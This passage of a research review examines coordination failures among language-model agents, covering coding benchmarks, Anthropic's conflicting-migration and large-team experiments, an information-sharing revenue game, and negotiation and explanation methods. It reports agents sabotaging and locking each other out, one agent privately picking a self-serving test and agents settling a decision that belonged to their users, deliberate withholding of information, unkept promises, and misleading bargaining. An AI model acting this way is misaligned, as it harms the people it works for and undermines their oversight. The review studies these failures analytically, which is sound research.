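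An agent may also acknowledge its partner's plan but ignore what follows from it. In a third task, A was adding a pattern for recognising GUIDs, a type of identifier, and warned B that adding the same pattern would cause a conflict. B answered that it would add the complete section, including A's pattern. The merge kept B's version of the pattern, which was wrong.

### Too little trust or too much

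Khatua and colleagues suggest that training contributes to the expectation failures. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't check, because users may try to mislead them. When a partner reports having added code at line 50, a cautious agent finds nothing there in its own copy and continues to trust what it sees. They call this the *trust paradox* and present it as a hypothesis. They did not compare models with different training or measure how much agents believed their partners.

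Their own examples include the opposite mistake, believing a false claim. One agent promised to add two settings, fallback_processor and max_batch_size, then said it had added both. Its partner accepted this, but the merged program contained only the first. In Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's household tasks, a robot gave up its own correct observation about a kettle because its partner contradicted it. A general reluctance to believe unverified claims can't explain these cases.

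A simpler explanation for the expectation failures is that agents lose track of the plan their partner sent. An agent may read its own file dozens of times and its partner's plan only once. Repeating the plan just before each edit would help distinguish the two explanations. If agents lose track of the plan, the reminder should help. If they disbelieve it, the reminder should help much less than showing them the partner's code.

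Making agents more trusting would also cause problems, because an agent that believed every promise would sometimes build on code that doesn't exist. Nearly a third of the failures the researchers read involved promises that an agent did not keep.

### Promises that a partner can check

Successful pairs sometimes did three things that the researchers rarely saw in failed pairs. They divided the roles and both confirmed the division, which corresponds to Clark and Brennan's acceptance phase. They claimed exact line ranges instead of general areas. When their approaches clashed, one agent set out complete alternatives for the other to choose from.

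In the Jinja task, for example, Agent 1 could have offered two options: (1) Agent 1 adds case_sensitive=False and reverse=False, and Agent 2 leaves the top of the function alone, or (2) Agent 2 adds the same two settings, and Agent 1 leaves that part alone. Agent 2 could then have answered with a single number, and either answer would have settled both the location and the default values.

The paper describes these behaviours as unprompted, but the instructions told agents to divide files by line range. Claiming lines only stops agents from editing the same lines. The complete options do more because they specify what the code will contain.

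Khatua and colleagues recommend commitments that a partner can verify, such as pasting the exact first line of a function, agreeing on where each piece will go, and testing the combined code before declaring it safe. While the workspaces are separate, a pasted line is still only a claim about the sender's copy, but the recipient can compare it with its own version at once, and anyone can compare it with the merged program later. Agent 2's report about groupby was specific enough to check this way, but Agent 1 didn't check it.

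Software can make such checks compulsory. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents on a programming team propose rules after repeated failures, and the system enforces the rules the team adopts. One rule required any change to a shared interface to match a written specification and pass up-to-date tests before approval. Fresh agents passed 25.4 per cent of test cases with no rules, 34.6 per cent with rules from an earlier project supplied as text, and 41.2 per cent when the software also enforced those rules. The gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

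### Later scores

The first CooperBench results used models from 2025. In May 2026, the project's reports site published results for GPT-5.5 on nearly all the tasks (CooperBench, 2026). A second CooperBench report (2026) compared more set-ups on about 50 of them.

| Set-up with GPT-5.5 | Subset | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 27% | not reported |
| One agent | 51% | 56% |
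| Two agents with shared Git | 56% | 51% |
| Lead and member, with shared notes and task list | 62% | 61% |
| The same without formal requests and replies | 70% | 62% |

When the agents could only send messages, GPT-5.5 had the same problem as the older models, and pairs succeeded about half as often as a single agent. When the agents could also fetch each other's code through Git, most or all of the gap disappeared. These pairs did slightly better than a single agent on the subset and slightly worse on the full set, which is more reliable.

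Seeing each other's code created a new problem. In 32 per cent of the tasks with shared Git, both agents submitted identical code. According to CooperBench, they had copied each other's work until only one of the two features was left.

The teams with a lead did better than a single agent. After the other agent finished, the lead spent about two more minutes combining the two features and running the tests again. This gave the team part of a solo agent's advantage, since one agent saw both halves together. The shared records also seem to help. On the subset, removing the shared notes cut successes from 31 of 50 to 15 of 46, and removing the task list cut them to 20 of 48. Removing the formal requests and replies did no harm.

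When CooperBench used a different agent program, the main group of failures came from code that merged cleanly and then broke, for instance because both agents had written the same helper function in different ways. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) introduces a benchmark that uses hidden tests to detect such failures. It compares agents working from out-of-date information with agents that can see the other agent's finished changes, which comes close to the counterfactual test for a mismatch.

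Du and colleagues report the highest later score. They excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken, and their system passed 79.1 per cent of the rest. On those remaining tasks, the best earlier pairs without a lead scored 59.1 per cent and the best teams with one scored 74.4 per cent. If over a quarter of the benchmark is faulty, the original success rates were probably too low for both pairs and single agents.

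A smaller comparison with one model is more informative about coordination. On 47 tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded in 26, an ordinary pair in 13 (again half the solo score), and a pair using Relic in 28. The comparison tests Relic as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the enforced rules contributed.

### Large teams and shared records

Adding agents does not always make a team worse. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents shared files while working on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar reasoning problems. A team that communicated solved as many problems as a group four times its size whose agents worked separately. But these agents didn't have to fit separate pieces of work together. One agent's discovery could help all the others, and one agent's wrong idea didn't have to end up in the final answer. Park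 and colleagues also found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or progress is hard to measure.

A mathematical proof is closer to the coding tasks because its pieces have to fit together. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 Anthropic agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Early attempts at the company's first proof of the theorem, published in September, failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on, and each proof had its own file.

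For the November run, Anthropic replaced the platform with general-purpose tools and had one agent lead 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, so a helper could look up what others were doing without relying on its memory of their messages. Each agent wrote in its own workspace and submitted its proofs to a common Git branch, where a grader checked them. Anthropic told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear.

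The experiment had no comparison group without the database, so it doesn't show how much the shared records helped. The agents also started with more shared information than the pairs in CooperBench. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, 47 results it had already proved, and a one-sentence outline of the approach.

The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If one agent proves a result and another relies on a different version of it, Lean rejects the second proof. Agents could still misunderstand each other's notes, but they could not finish a proof that depended on the misunderstanding. Most software has no check this strict, so both versions of groupby run without an error unless someone has written a test that checks whether "CA" and "ca" are grouped together.

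## Failures that a shared model would not cure: contradictory assignments and withheld help

Every pair of features in CooperBench could work together in one program, so better-informed agents could in principle always have succeeded. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agents could not all have finished their jobs, however much they knew. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model one Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) and told the first to migrate it to Go, the second to Rust and the third to TypeScript.

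The three agents each worked from their own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs for each model. 송 (2026), in the Korean news report *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격*, lists the six models as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

Agents of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other more and more aggressively. Anthropic classified the runs by how the conflict ended. In a truce, all three agents agreed on a way to end it. In a settlement by force, one agent shut the others out of the system. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refused to go on. The remaining runs never settled.

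Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

These labels describe only how a run ended. Some Mythos runs count as truces even though one agent first shut the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic points out that more capable models can also take forceful action faster. The labels may also exaggerate differences between individual agents, because one aggressive agent can settle a run by force, while a truce needs all three. If each agent independently had a 20 per cent chance of using force, at least one would do so in nearly half of the runs (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49).

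### The false belief and the real conflict

Each agent lacked some information and filled the gap with a guess. Suppose the Rust agent finds that a TypeScript version has replaced its own. In this situation, the models tended to conclude that someone was trying to stop them, when in fact the other agent was following an instruction just like theirs.

The same thing could happen to three decorators who work different shifts and have each been told to paint the same wall a different colour. Each finds the wall repainted every day and suspects vandalism. Once they meet, the suspicion disappears, but the wall can still be only one colour. Likewise, no plan in F, the set of plans that are really possible, fulfils more than one of the three migration orders, and correcting an agent's beliefs can't add such a plan to F.

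The false belief can also be self-fulfilling. Once one agent retaliates, the others have good evidence of hostility, and an explanation that would have satisfied them in the first ten minutes may not convince them after two hours. Hammond and Brehmer described how honest disagreements between people can similarly become real conflicts after enough mutual suspicion.

The counterfactual test gives all sides the true facts and runs the task again. Here, telling the agents about each other's orders at the start might prevent the sabotage, but all three orders would still be impossible to fulfil together. An experimenter therefore has to decide beforehand whether the sabotage or the incompatibility of the orders counts as the failure.

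Anthropic did not report a version in which the agents knew about each other from the start. The nearest evidence comes from runs in which agents came to see the others' behaviour as the result of conflicting instructions. These agents could stop fighting, and many removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and left apologies in files or in notes attached to their code. But they may have been more inclined to make peace anyway. Accurate beliefs could also make the conflict worse, since an agent that knows its rivals have orders to continue has a stronger reason to shut them out early.

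Even an agent that knows what the others want to do may not know whether they are allowed to do it. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler warns that two agents could cause a security incident just by failing to understand each other's intent or authority. One Mythos Preview agent considered shutting the other two out and noted that this might harm "real colleagues". It was unsure who they were, but it no longer treated them simply as obstacles.

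### Why a truce should end with a question to a human

In many of the successful runs, the agents asked a human to step in. This is sensible because the agents can't tell why their orders contradict each other. Three managers may want three different languages, or one manager who wants a single language may have forgotten to cancel two old orders. Only the people who gave the orders can find out which is true, and only they have the authority to withdraw one. Until they do, any work one agent completes is likely to undo another's, whereas a pause is easy to reverse.

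Asking takes time. A truce that waits for an answer ends with no finished migrations, while a run settled by force can end with one. A score that counted finished migrations would therefore wrongly rank that run above the truce.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents reached a different kind of truce by agreeing to a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each language. In one run, the Rust agent reasoned privately that Rust would probably win, and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping", or picking the measure that suited it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their orders.

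The private reasoning shows that the winner chose the test with its own chances in mind, although the messages alone show three agents agreeing on a neutral test and accepting the result. The agents also made a decision that belonged to their users, who may have cared about things a performance test does not measure, such as whether their team already knows Go. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, so the 98 per cent figure is not the share of runs in which Mythos 5 left the decision to a human.

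### Withholding help that costs nothing

The migration agents had incompatible orders. But in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents the same order, to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue, and an agent lost nothing by helping another.

The game starts with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks. Every task needs four pieces and earns $10,000 when the agent submits it. A public directory shows who holds what. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can request, send and submit as much as it likes at no cost, and it keeps a copy of any piece it sends.

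An agent's own revenue depends only on the tasks it submits, so sending a piece doesn't change it. A purely selfish agent would be indifferent to sending, while an agent that followed its instructions would always send. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the *instruction-utility gap*. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a selfish player gains by refusing to cooperate.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent that requests pieces in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues ran eight models five times each, always in groups of ten copies of one model.

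A low score could mean that agents refuse to send information or that they fail to ask for it and use it. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requests every missing piece from everyone who holds it, and the agents decide whether to send it. In the other, software truthfully answers every request, and the agents decide what to request and when to submit. The table shows the share of the 204 tasks that agents completed.

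| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

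GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash have fairly similar scores in the first column but opposite weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash does badly when it has to send its own requests but well when the software sends them. GPT-5 Mini does badly when the agents have to answer requests but almost perfectly when the software answers them.

Automation complements the counterfactual test, which changes what agents know. By changing which steps the agents control, automation can locate a failure even when they all know enough to succeed. The solo baseline could not do this, because an agent working alone has nobody to refuse help to.

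Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall under automated requests to agents that withhold, delay or alter information. Their figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. With requests automated, o3 left 57 per cent of its ready tasks unsubmitted, o3-mini 39 per cent and GPT-5 Mini 30 per cent. Submitting them would have brought their totals to about 73, 58 and 54 tasks, still far below 204. The totals could have been somewhat higher, because new tasks would have replaced the submitted ones. The same models submitted nearly every ready task when answers were automated, so they were capable of it. Handling other agents' requests may have distracted them from their own work.

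o3-mini's results are especially strange. Its score fell from 50 to 17 per cent when the software took over the requests, although this should have made its job easier. It also answered a smaller share of requests, 77 per cent instead of 95. The automation evidently changed more than the one step it replaced.

Even occasional withholding greatly reduces the chance of completing a task that needs several pieces. When requests were automated, o3 answered 62 per cent of them. At that rate, an agent that needed all four pieces from others and had one independent chance to get each would receive the full set only 15 per cent of the time (0.62⁴). This is only an illustration, because agents in the game could ask again or try another holder.

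The paper's evidence that capability does not predict cooperation is weaker than its evidence that models withhold help. The correlation between the models' general ability and their score is 0.16, but with eight models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The gap between o3 (17 per cent) and o3-mini (50 per cent) also disappears when requests are automated.

### Unwilling or mistaken

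Each agent also wrote down private thoughts, and the researchers searched 8,807 of them for phrases such as "bargaining chip" and "secure what I need first". They found such language in 39.3 per cent of o3's thoughts, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5 Mini's and none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The search also counted the word "leverage", which has harmless uses, but those are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

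An observer who read only o3-mini's thoughts would be misled about the model. Only 0.1 per cent of them contained this language, even though its groups completed just 27 tasks on average in the runs that the researchers searched. GPT-4.1 Mini also did badly, and only 0.3 per cent of its thoughts contained the language. But when the answers were automated, o3-mini reached 92 per cent of the maximum and GPT-4.1 Mini only 14 per cent, a difference in ability that was not visible in their thoughts.

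Yadav and colleagues conclude that the withholding was deliberate and not a misunderstanding. But an agent can deliberately withhold something because it has misunderstood the rules. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", although it would have kept the information even after sending it. The paper's example of an agent's full instructions tells it to "transfer" information and does not state that the sender keeps a copy. The agent could infer this from its own list, which still includes pieces it has sent, but it might not.

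Another o3 agent thought that a piece with a value of 100 would make "a great bargaining chip". The value is only the piece's content and doesn't affect what a task earns, so this agent may have mistaken a figure in a report for a price. Two quotations are too few to show how common such errors were. Adding a sentence to the instructions, such as "you keep a copy of everything you send, and its value does not affect your revenue", would test how much of the withholding depends on these errors.

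### Explicit steps and small bonuses

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies: spelling out the best policy in the instructions, paying the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece shared, and hiding the other agents' revenues and some other information. The table again shows the share of the 204 tasks that the agents completed.

| Model | No remedy | Explicit steps | Bonus | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
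| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

According to the paper, explicit steps help models that lack competence, and bonuses help models that lack cooperation. The results for o3 fit this, since the bonus nearly tripled its output and helped more than the explicit steps did. The results for GPT-5 Mini do not fit, because the explicit steps doubled its output and helped more than the bonus did, even though its main weakness was in answering requests.

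One of those steps was to send information to agents who had requested it. GPT-5 Mini may not have understood that the general instruction to cooperate required this, in which case some of its apparent unwillingness was misunderstanding. The bonus is also hard to interpret, because it gives a selfish agent a reason to send and also lets an obedient agent infer that the people running the game want it to send.

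Hiding information more than doubled GPT-4.1 Mini's very low output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent. The researchers suggest that some models become competitive when they can compare revenues, while others use the figures to coordinate. They also removed public system messages and the agents' record of their own earlier thoughts, so the effect of hiding the revenue figures alone is unknown.

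### Mixed cases

Agents can also keep useful facts to themselves without refusing a request. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents discussed a decision, such as whom to hire, and then voted between two options. The facts that the whole group knew favoured the worse option, and individual agents held the facts that should have changed the decision. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. The other models' groups did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

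Agents in both this experiment and the revenue game fail to share useful information, but the two failures need different remedies. Giving every agent all the facts should fix most of the voting failures, as the single agent's results suggest. In the revenue game, the agents already know who holds each piece of information and who is asking for it, and some still don't send it.

Agents that work for different people can have several of these problems at once. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) built four environments in which simulated users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some made unsupported claims about other people.

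An agent that overrides a request may have put its own user first, or it may never have learned of the request. If an agent orders a meat pizza for a group with one vegetarian, the order looks equally selfish whether the agent ignored the vegetarian's message or hadn't read it. Using one agent for everyone doesn't show which explanation is right, because that agent has all the requests and no single user to favour.

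For the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This rescued more of the failed orders than running them again did, so the improvement was not just luck, and some of the failures probably came from missing information. For the shared budget, appointing a team leader and stating the priorities clearly helped. Clear priorities could have helped by correcting a false belief about what mattered most or by settling a real dispute over whose project came first. One test would be to give the agents the same facts about every project without ranking the projects. If the agents still failed to agree, they would have needed a decision about whose project came first.

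## Three methods for repairing a mismatch: argument, model correction and interruption

To *repair* a mismatch, agents have to notice it, correct it and act on the corrected model. Instructions to share project lists, ask and recheck, or make verifiable promises each help with part of this. Researchers have also developed three more complete methods. In argument, bargainers give reasons for their offers and attack each other's reasons. In model correction, an agent calculates which corrections its listener needs. In interruption, a third agent breaks in with a question. Bargaining is a hard test for all of these methods because an agent may profit from its partner's mistake.

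### Arguing over a nail

In *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, Parsons, Sierra and Jennings (1998) designed agents that send their reasons with their offers. Each agent starts with a goal, some possessions and some rules about what it can do with them. In the main example, two agents are decorating.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Hang a picture | Hang a mirror |
| Possessions | Picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | Mirror, nail |
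| Known way to hang a picture | Hammer and nail | None |
| Known way to hang a mirror | Screw and screwdriver | Hammer and nail |

A asks B for the nail and explains that it needs one to hang a picture. B refuses, explaining that it needs the nail to hang a mirror. A replies that a screw and a screwdriver would hold the mirror, and that B can have both. B accepts and gives A the nail.

B's refusal is a *rebuttal*, an argument against A's conclusion that B should hand over the nail. A's reply *undercuts* B's argument by attacking one of its steps, the claim that B needs the nail. When B knows only one way to reach a goal, it must, under its planning rules, obtain everything needed for it. Once B learns of a second way, this requirement no longer applies and B has no remaining objection.

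This was a false conflict, and neither agent could have ended it alone. B did not know that a screw would do. A knew, but did not know that B wanted to hang a mirror until B gave that as its reason. If B had simply said no, A might have offered money for the nail, but bargaining over the price could only have changed who got it, and either the mirror or the picture would have stayed on the floor. Van Veenen and Prakken point out in *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation* that giving a reason for rejecting an offer helps the other side make a better one, and that the other side can dispute the reason if it is flawed.

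Parsons and colleagues presented a design without an experiment, and listed building a working system as future work. Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues (2009) later ran experiments on societies of software agents. Agents with imperfect knowledge did better when they could argue. Arguing helped more when resources were scarce, and was more efficient early in a negotiation than late. The effect of scarcity makes sense, because agents don't need to argue over a resource when there is enough for all of them.

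The method depends on a rule that Parsons and colleagues call "Trust", under which an agent believes whatever another agent tells it. If A is wrong about the screw, B adopts the error and the mirror falls. Language models do not follow such a rule consistently. The coding and household agents ignored some true reports and accepted some false ones.

An agent also can't easily attack an unstated assumption. In the Stanford dispute over project_c, neither agent wrote down its assumption that the name meant the same project on both lists. In a footnote that touches on this problem, Parsons and colleagues write that agents should, strictly, send each other their rules in full instead of the rules' names, because the agents may use different naming conventions.

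A was willing to correct B because doing so freed the nail. Suppose instead that B already owns a screw and a screwdriver but believes that only a nail will hold a mirror, and A has a spare nail for sale. A then earns more by keeping quiet. The design permits this because an agent may withhold its reasons when giving them would be against its interests. Under the Trust rule, A could even tell B that screws never hold mirrors, and B would believe it.

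### Calculating the smallest correction

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan et al., 2017) studies a robot that has to explain its plan to a person. The robot plans with its own model of the task, Mᴿ, and the person judges the plan with a different model, Mᴴ. Each model lists the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. The best plan in Mᴿ may look wasteful or impossible in Mᴴ.

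*Model reconciliation* means correcting Mᴴ until the robot's plan is also the best plan there. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M. The corrected model M′ must satisfy

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

and every correction must agree with Mᴿ. The smallest set of corrections that achieves this is a *minimally complete explanation*.

The robot in the paper's example has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. It plans to deliver a block by picking it up, tucking, moving and putting it down. The person thinks tucking is unnecessary. Adding one fact to the person's model, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the robot's plan the best one in that model.

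The person still doesn't know that moving also requires crouching, or that the robot crouches automatically when it tucks. If they later learn only the first fact, they will expect a separate crouching step and the plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer explanation that remains valid whatever true corrections the person receives later. In this example, it consists of both facts.

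The same method can show an agent that a joint plan is feasible. Suppose the two neighbours from earlier each want their hired van for four hours. B proposes that A drive from 9:00 to 13:00 and B from 13:00 to 17:00. Their models differ on three points, and B is right about all three.

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Van due back | 14:00 | 17:00 |
| Time needed to change drivers | One hour, at the depot | None |
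| Deposit | £100 | £200 |

In A's model, the plan takes nine hours and the van is available for only five. The search starts from A's model and tries one correction at a time:

- With the right return time, the van is available for eight hours, but the plan still takes nine.
- With the right changeover time, the plan takes eight hours, but the van is available for only five.
- With the right deposit, nothing changes.

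The search then tries pairs. With the return time and the changeover time corrected, the plan takes eight hours and the van is available for eight. Both neighbours get the time they want, so B can send these two facts and leave out the deposit. Because the search tries smaller sets first, the first set that works is also the smallest.

Showing that a plan is possible may not be enough. If A also wrongly believed that the hire firm had a cheaper van free that day, A would accept that B's plan could work but still prefer the cheaper van. B would have to correct that belief too.

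Three differences between the two models give eight possible sets of corrections, and ten give 1,024. To save time, Chakraborti and colleagues' program first tries corrections that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expects. They tested it on standard planning problems, creating each "human" model by deleting random parts of the robot's. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, two or three corrections were enough. But the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences, and 48 seconds to nearly two hours with ten. A faster, approximate search sometimes stopped too soon. In two delivery problems, it returned three corrections when the plan needed five.

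These tests measured the program and involved no people. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, there can be several smallest explanations, and users do not value them equally even when they are equivalent in theory.

### What the explainer has to know

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot can read the person's model, although they acknowledge that a real robot would have to learn it. Learning the partner's model is usually the hard part for bargaining agents. B can calculate the right correction only if it knows that A has the wrong return time, and the negotiating agents that Li and colleagues tested often misjudged their partners. An agent that guesses wrong may correct a belief its partner does not hold. It would do better to ask why its partner rejects the plan, as agents do when they negotiate by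 argument.

The method also assumes that the explainer is right, since every correction moves the listener towards the explainer's model. If A correctly believed that the van was due back at 17:00 and B believed 21:00, B's "correction" would leave both of them wrong. The listener may try to change the explainer's model instead, but the search can't determine which of them is right.

Even a perfect explanation may not produce agreement, because the equation measures the plan against the robot's goal as the listener understands it. A shop's agent could make a buyer understand exactly why a high price is best for the shop, and the buyer would still refuse to pay it.

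An explainer with its own interests can exploit the method without lying. In the book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the process begins when someone asks why the agent chose its plan. Suppose A believes the van is due back at 14:00, but B knows it is due at 17:00. B proposes that A keep the van until 11:30 and B have it after that. A sees an equal split of five hours and asks nothing. Because the plan looks fair in A's model, the smallest set of corrections is empty, and B gets the van for five and a half hours. Chakraborti and colleagues raise a more obvious danger, which is that if corrections no longer have to agree with Mᴿ, the robot can offer explanations it knows to be false.

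### Interrupting with a question

A third agent can sometimes help without knowing who is right. *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (Nath, Graff and colleagues, 2025) defines a *frictive state* as one in which participants hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task. The state is *functionally* frictive if the disagreement blocks progress or creates a serious risk of failure. The neighbours' disagreement about the deposit would be only frictive, but their disagreement about the return time would be functionally frictive because it affects which plans they accept.

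A *friction intervention* prompts the participants to slow down and re-examine their beliefs. It does not have to support either side. For example, a third agent could ask the neighbours, "What return time does the contract give?"

To train such an agent, the researchers had GPT-4o read dialogues, describe the conflict of beliefs in ordinary language, and write and score several possible interventions. They then trained a small Llama 3 model to prefer the high-scoring interventions. Their training method compares interventions with and without the description of the conflict, to teach the model which conflicts matter and how to respond to them.

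*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) tests the trained agent on two group tasks. In one, a group sees four cards, such as D, A, 4 and 7, and has to decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Many people also choose the 4, but no letter on its other side could break the rule. In the other task, the group uses a balance scale to work out the weights of five blocks.

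In a sample conversation in the conference version of the paper (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026), the agent asks whether checking the 4 reveals anything important about vowels, and the group works out that it doesn't. The agent also asks why the 7 is relevant, and the group gives a good reason. A question can therefore expose a mistake without making the group abandon a correct belief.

Participants may not take a prompt as the agent meant it. If the agent suggests checking an odd number, for example, the group may add the 7 but keep the 4, leaving its answer wrong. The researchers also tested an extreme case in which they told participants to acknowledge each intervention but not use it in their next action. They ran 50 ten-turn conversations for each task, with language models as the participants. The table compares the friction agent with three agents that started from the same Llama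 model but had different training.

| Training | Card problems solved: ordinary | Card problems solved: resisting | Facts agreed about weights: ordinary | Facts agreed about weights: resisting | Errors about weights: ordinary | Errors about weights: resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 48.5% | 52.6% | 5.1 | 8.3 | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| Standard preference training | 41.8% | 42.8% | 5.7 | 5.8 | 16.6% | 8.4% |
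| Imitating whole conversations | 36.9% | 47.4% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Imitating single replies | 35.5% | 28.3% | 4.3 | 3.9 | 12.4% | 9.9% |

Groups with the friction agent solved the most card problems in both conditions. The amount of common ground is a poor measure of success because groups can agree on false claims. With ordinary participants, the agent with standard preference training helped groups agree on slightly more claims about the weights than the friction agent did, but the share of those claims that were wrong was more than twice as high.

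Oddly, groups with the friction agent did better when they were told not to use its suggestions. Nath and colleagues suggest that participants kept repeating and rephrasing its points until they settled on a shared view. Repetition may also have inflated the number of agreed facts, because GPT-4o counted them from the dialogue. The interventions may also not have caused much of the success. Testing this would require groups with no third agent, but the main results compare only groups that had one. Groups with the friction agent improved on their members' initial answers to the card problem, but discussion alone might have produced that improvement.

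The resisting condition imitates stubbornness but not deception, because all the participants wanted the right answer. In a negotiation, B could appear to cooperate with the third agent and still hide the return time. If B never mentions 17:00, the conversation contains no contradiction for the agent to detect. A prompt to check the contract could still reveal the truth, so a third agent is likely to be most useful when there is a record that neither side controls.

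### When a repair is urgent

Nath and colleagues warn that arbitrary interruptions would distract a group, but their agent spoke on every turn, so the experiment did not test when it should speak. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) provide some evidence in *Are you with me?* about what an agent would need to look for to decide this. They studied 20 pairs of people playing a search game. One player was given written descriptions of the targets but could not see far, while the other had powerful binoculars but no descriptions. Each pair played four levels of eight minutes.

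A language model examined the transcripts for contradictions between the players, *omissions* (where one player's mental model lacked something the other believed), false beliefs and unsupported beliefs. It found 1,447 discrepancies, between 44 and 176 per pair. Omissions were the most common, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare.

An agent that waits for people to disagree would therefore miss most of these discrepancies. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz give the example of a hazardous-materials specialist who knows that a team needs special gear near a spill, while the team leader doesn't know this. The two never contradict each other, because the subject hasn't come up. Missing an update can also leave one person believing something that is no longer true.

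Kowalyshyn and Scheutz argue that the urgency of a repair depends on what the team is about to do. Contradictions are most urgent when people must act together at once, false beliefs when someone is already acting on them, and omissions when the consequences can't be undone. In the Stanford game, this would mean checking for missing information before the first agent finalizes its purchase, even if the conversation seems friendly.

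They did not test this rule or try to repair any of the discrepancies, but they found that pairs with many discrepancies in the first three levels tended to have many in the fourth (a correlation of 0.56). They point out that this may only mean some pairs have consistently more trouble than others. The correlation could still help a monitor decide which teams to watch.

### Profiting from a partner's ignorance

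Agents sometimes try to profit from what a partner doesn't know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over cheap groceries. The seller had a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one, and some price always suited both. In some games, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and the range in which its partner's lay. In one game, a seller whose limit was $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price".

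Another language model rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). The informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". The uninformed agents were slightly more trusting than sceptical. Yet the informed agents got the smaller share of the gains from trade. The ranges in the table cover five models, each playing against a copy of itself.

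| Who knew both limits | Seller's share | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Seller only | 28–42% | 58–70% |
| Buyer only | 62–68% | 32–37% |
| Both | 43–50% | 50–56% |

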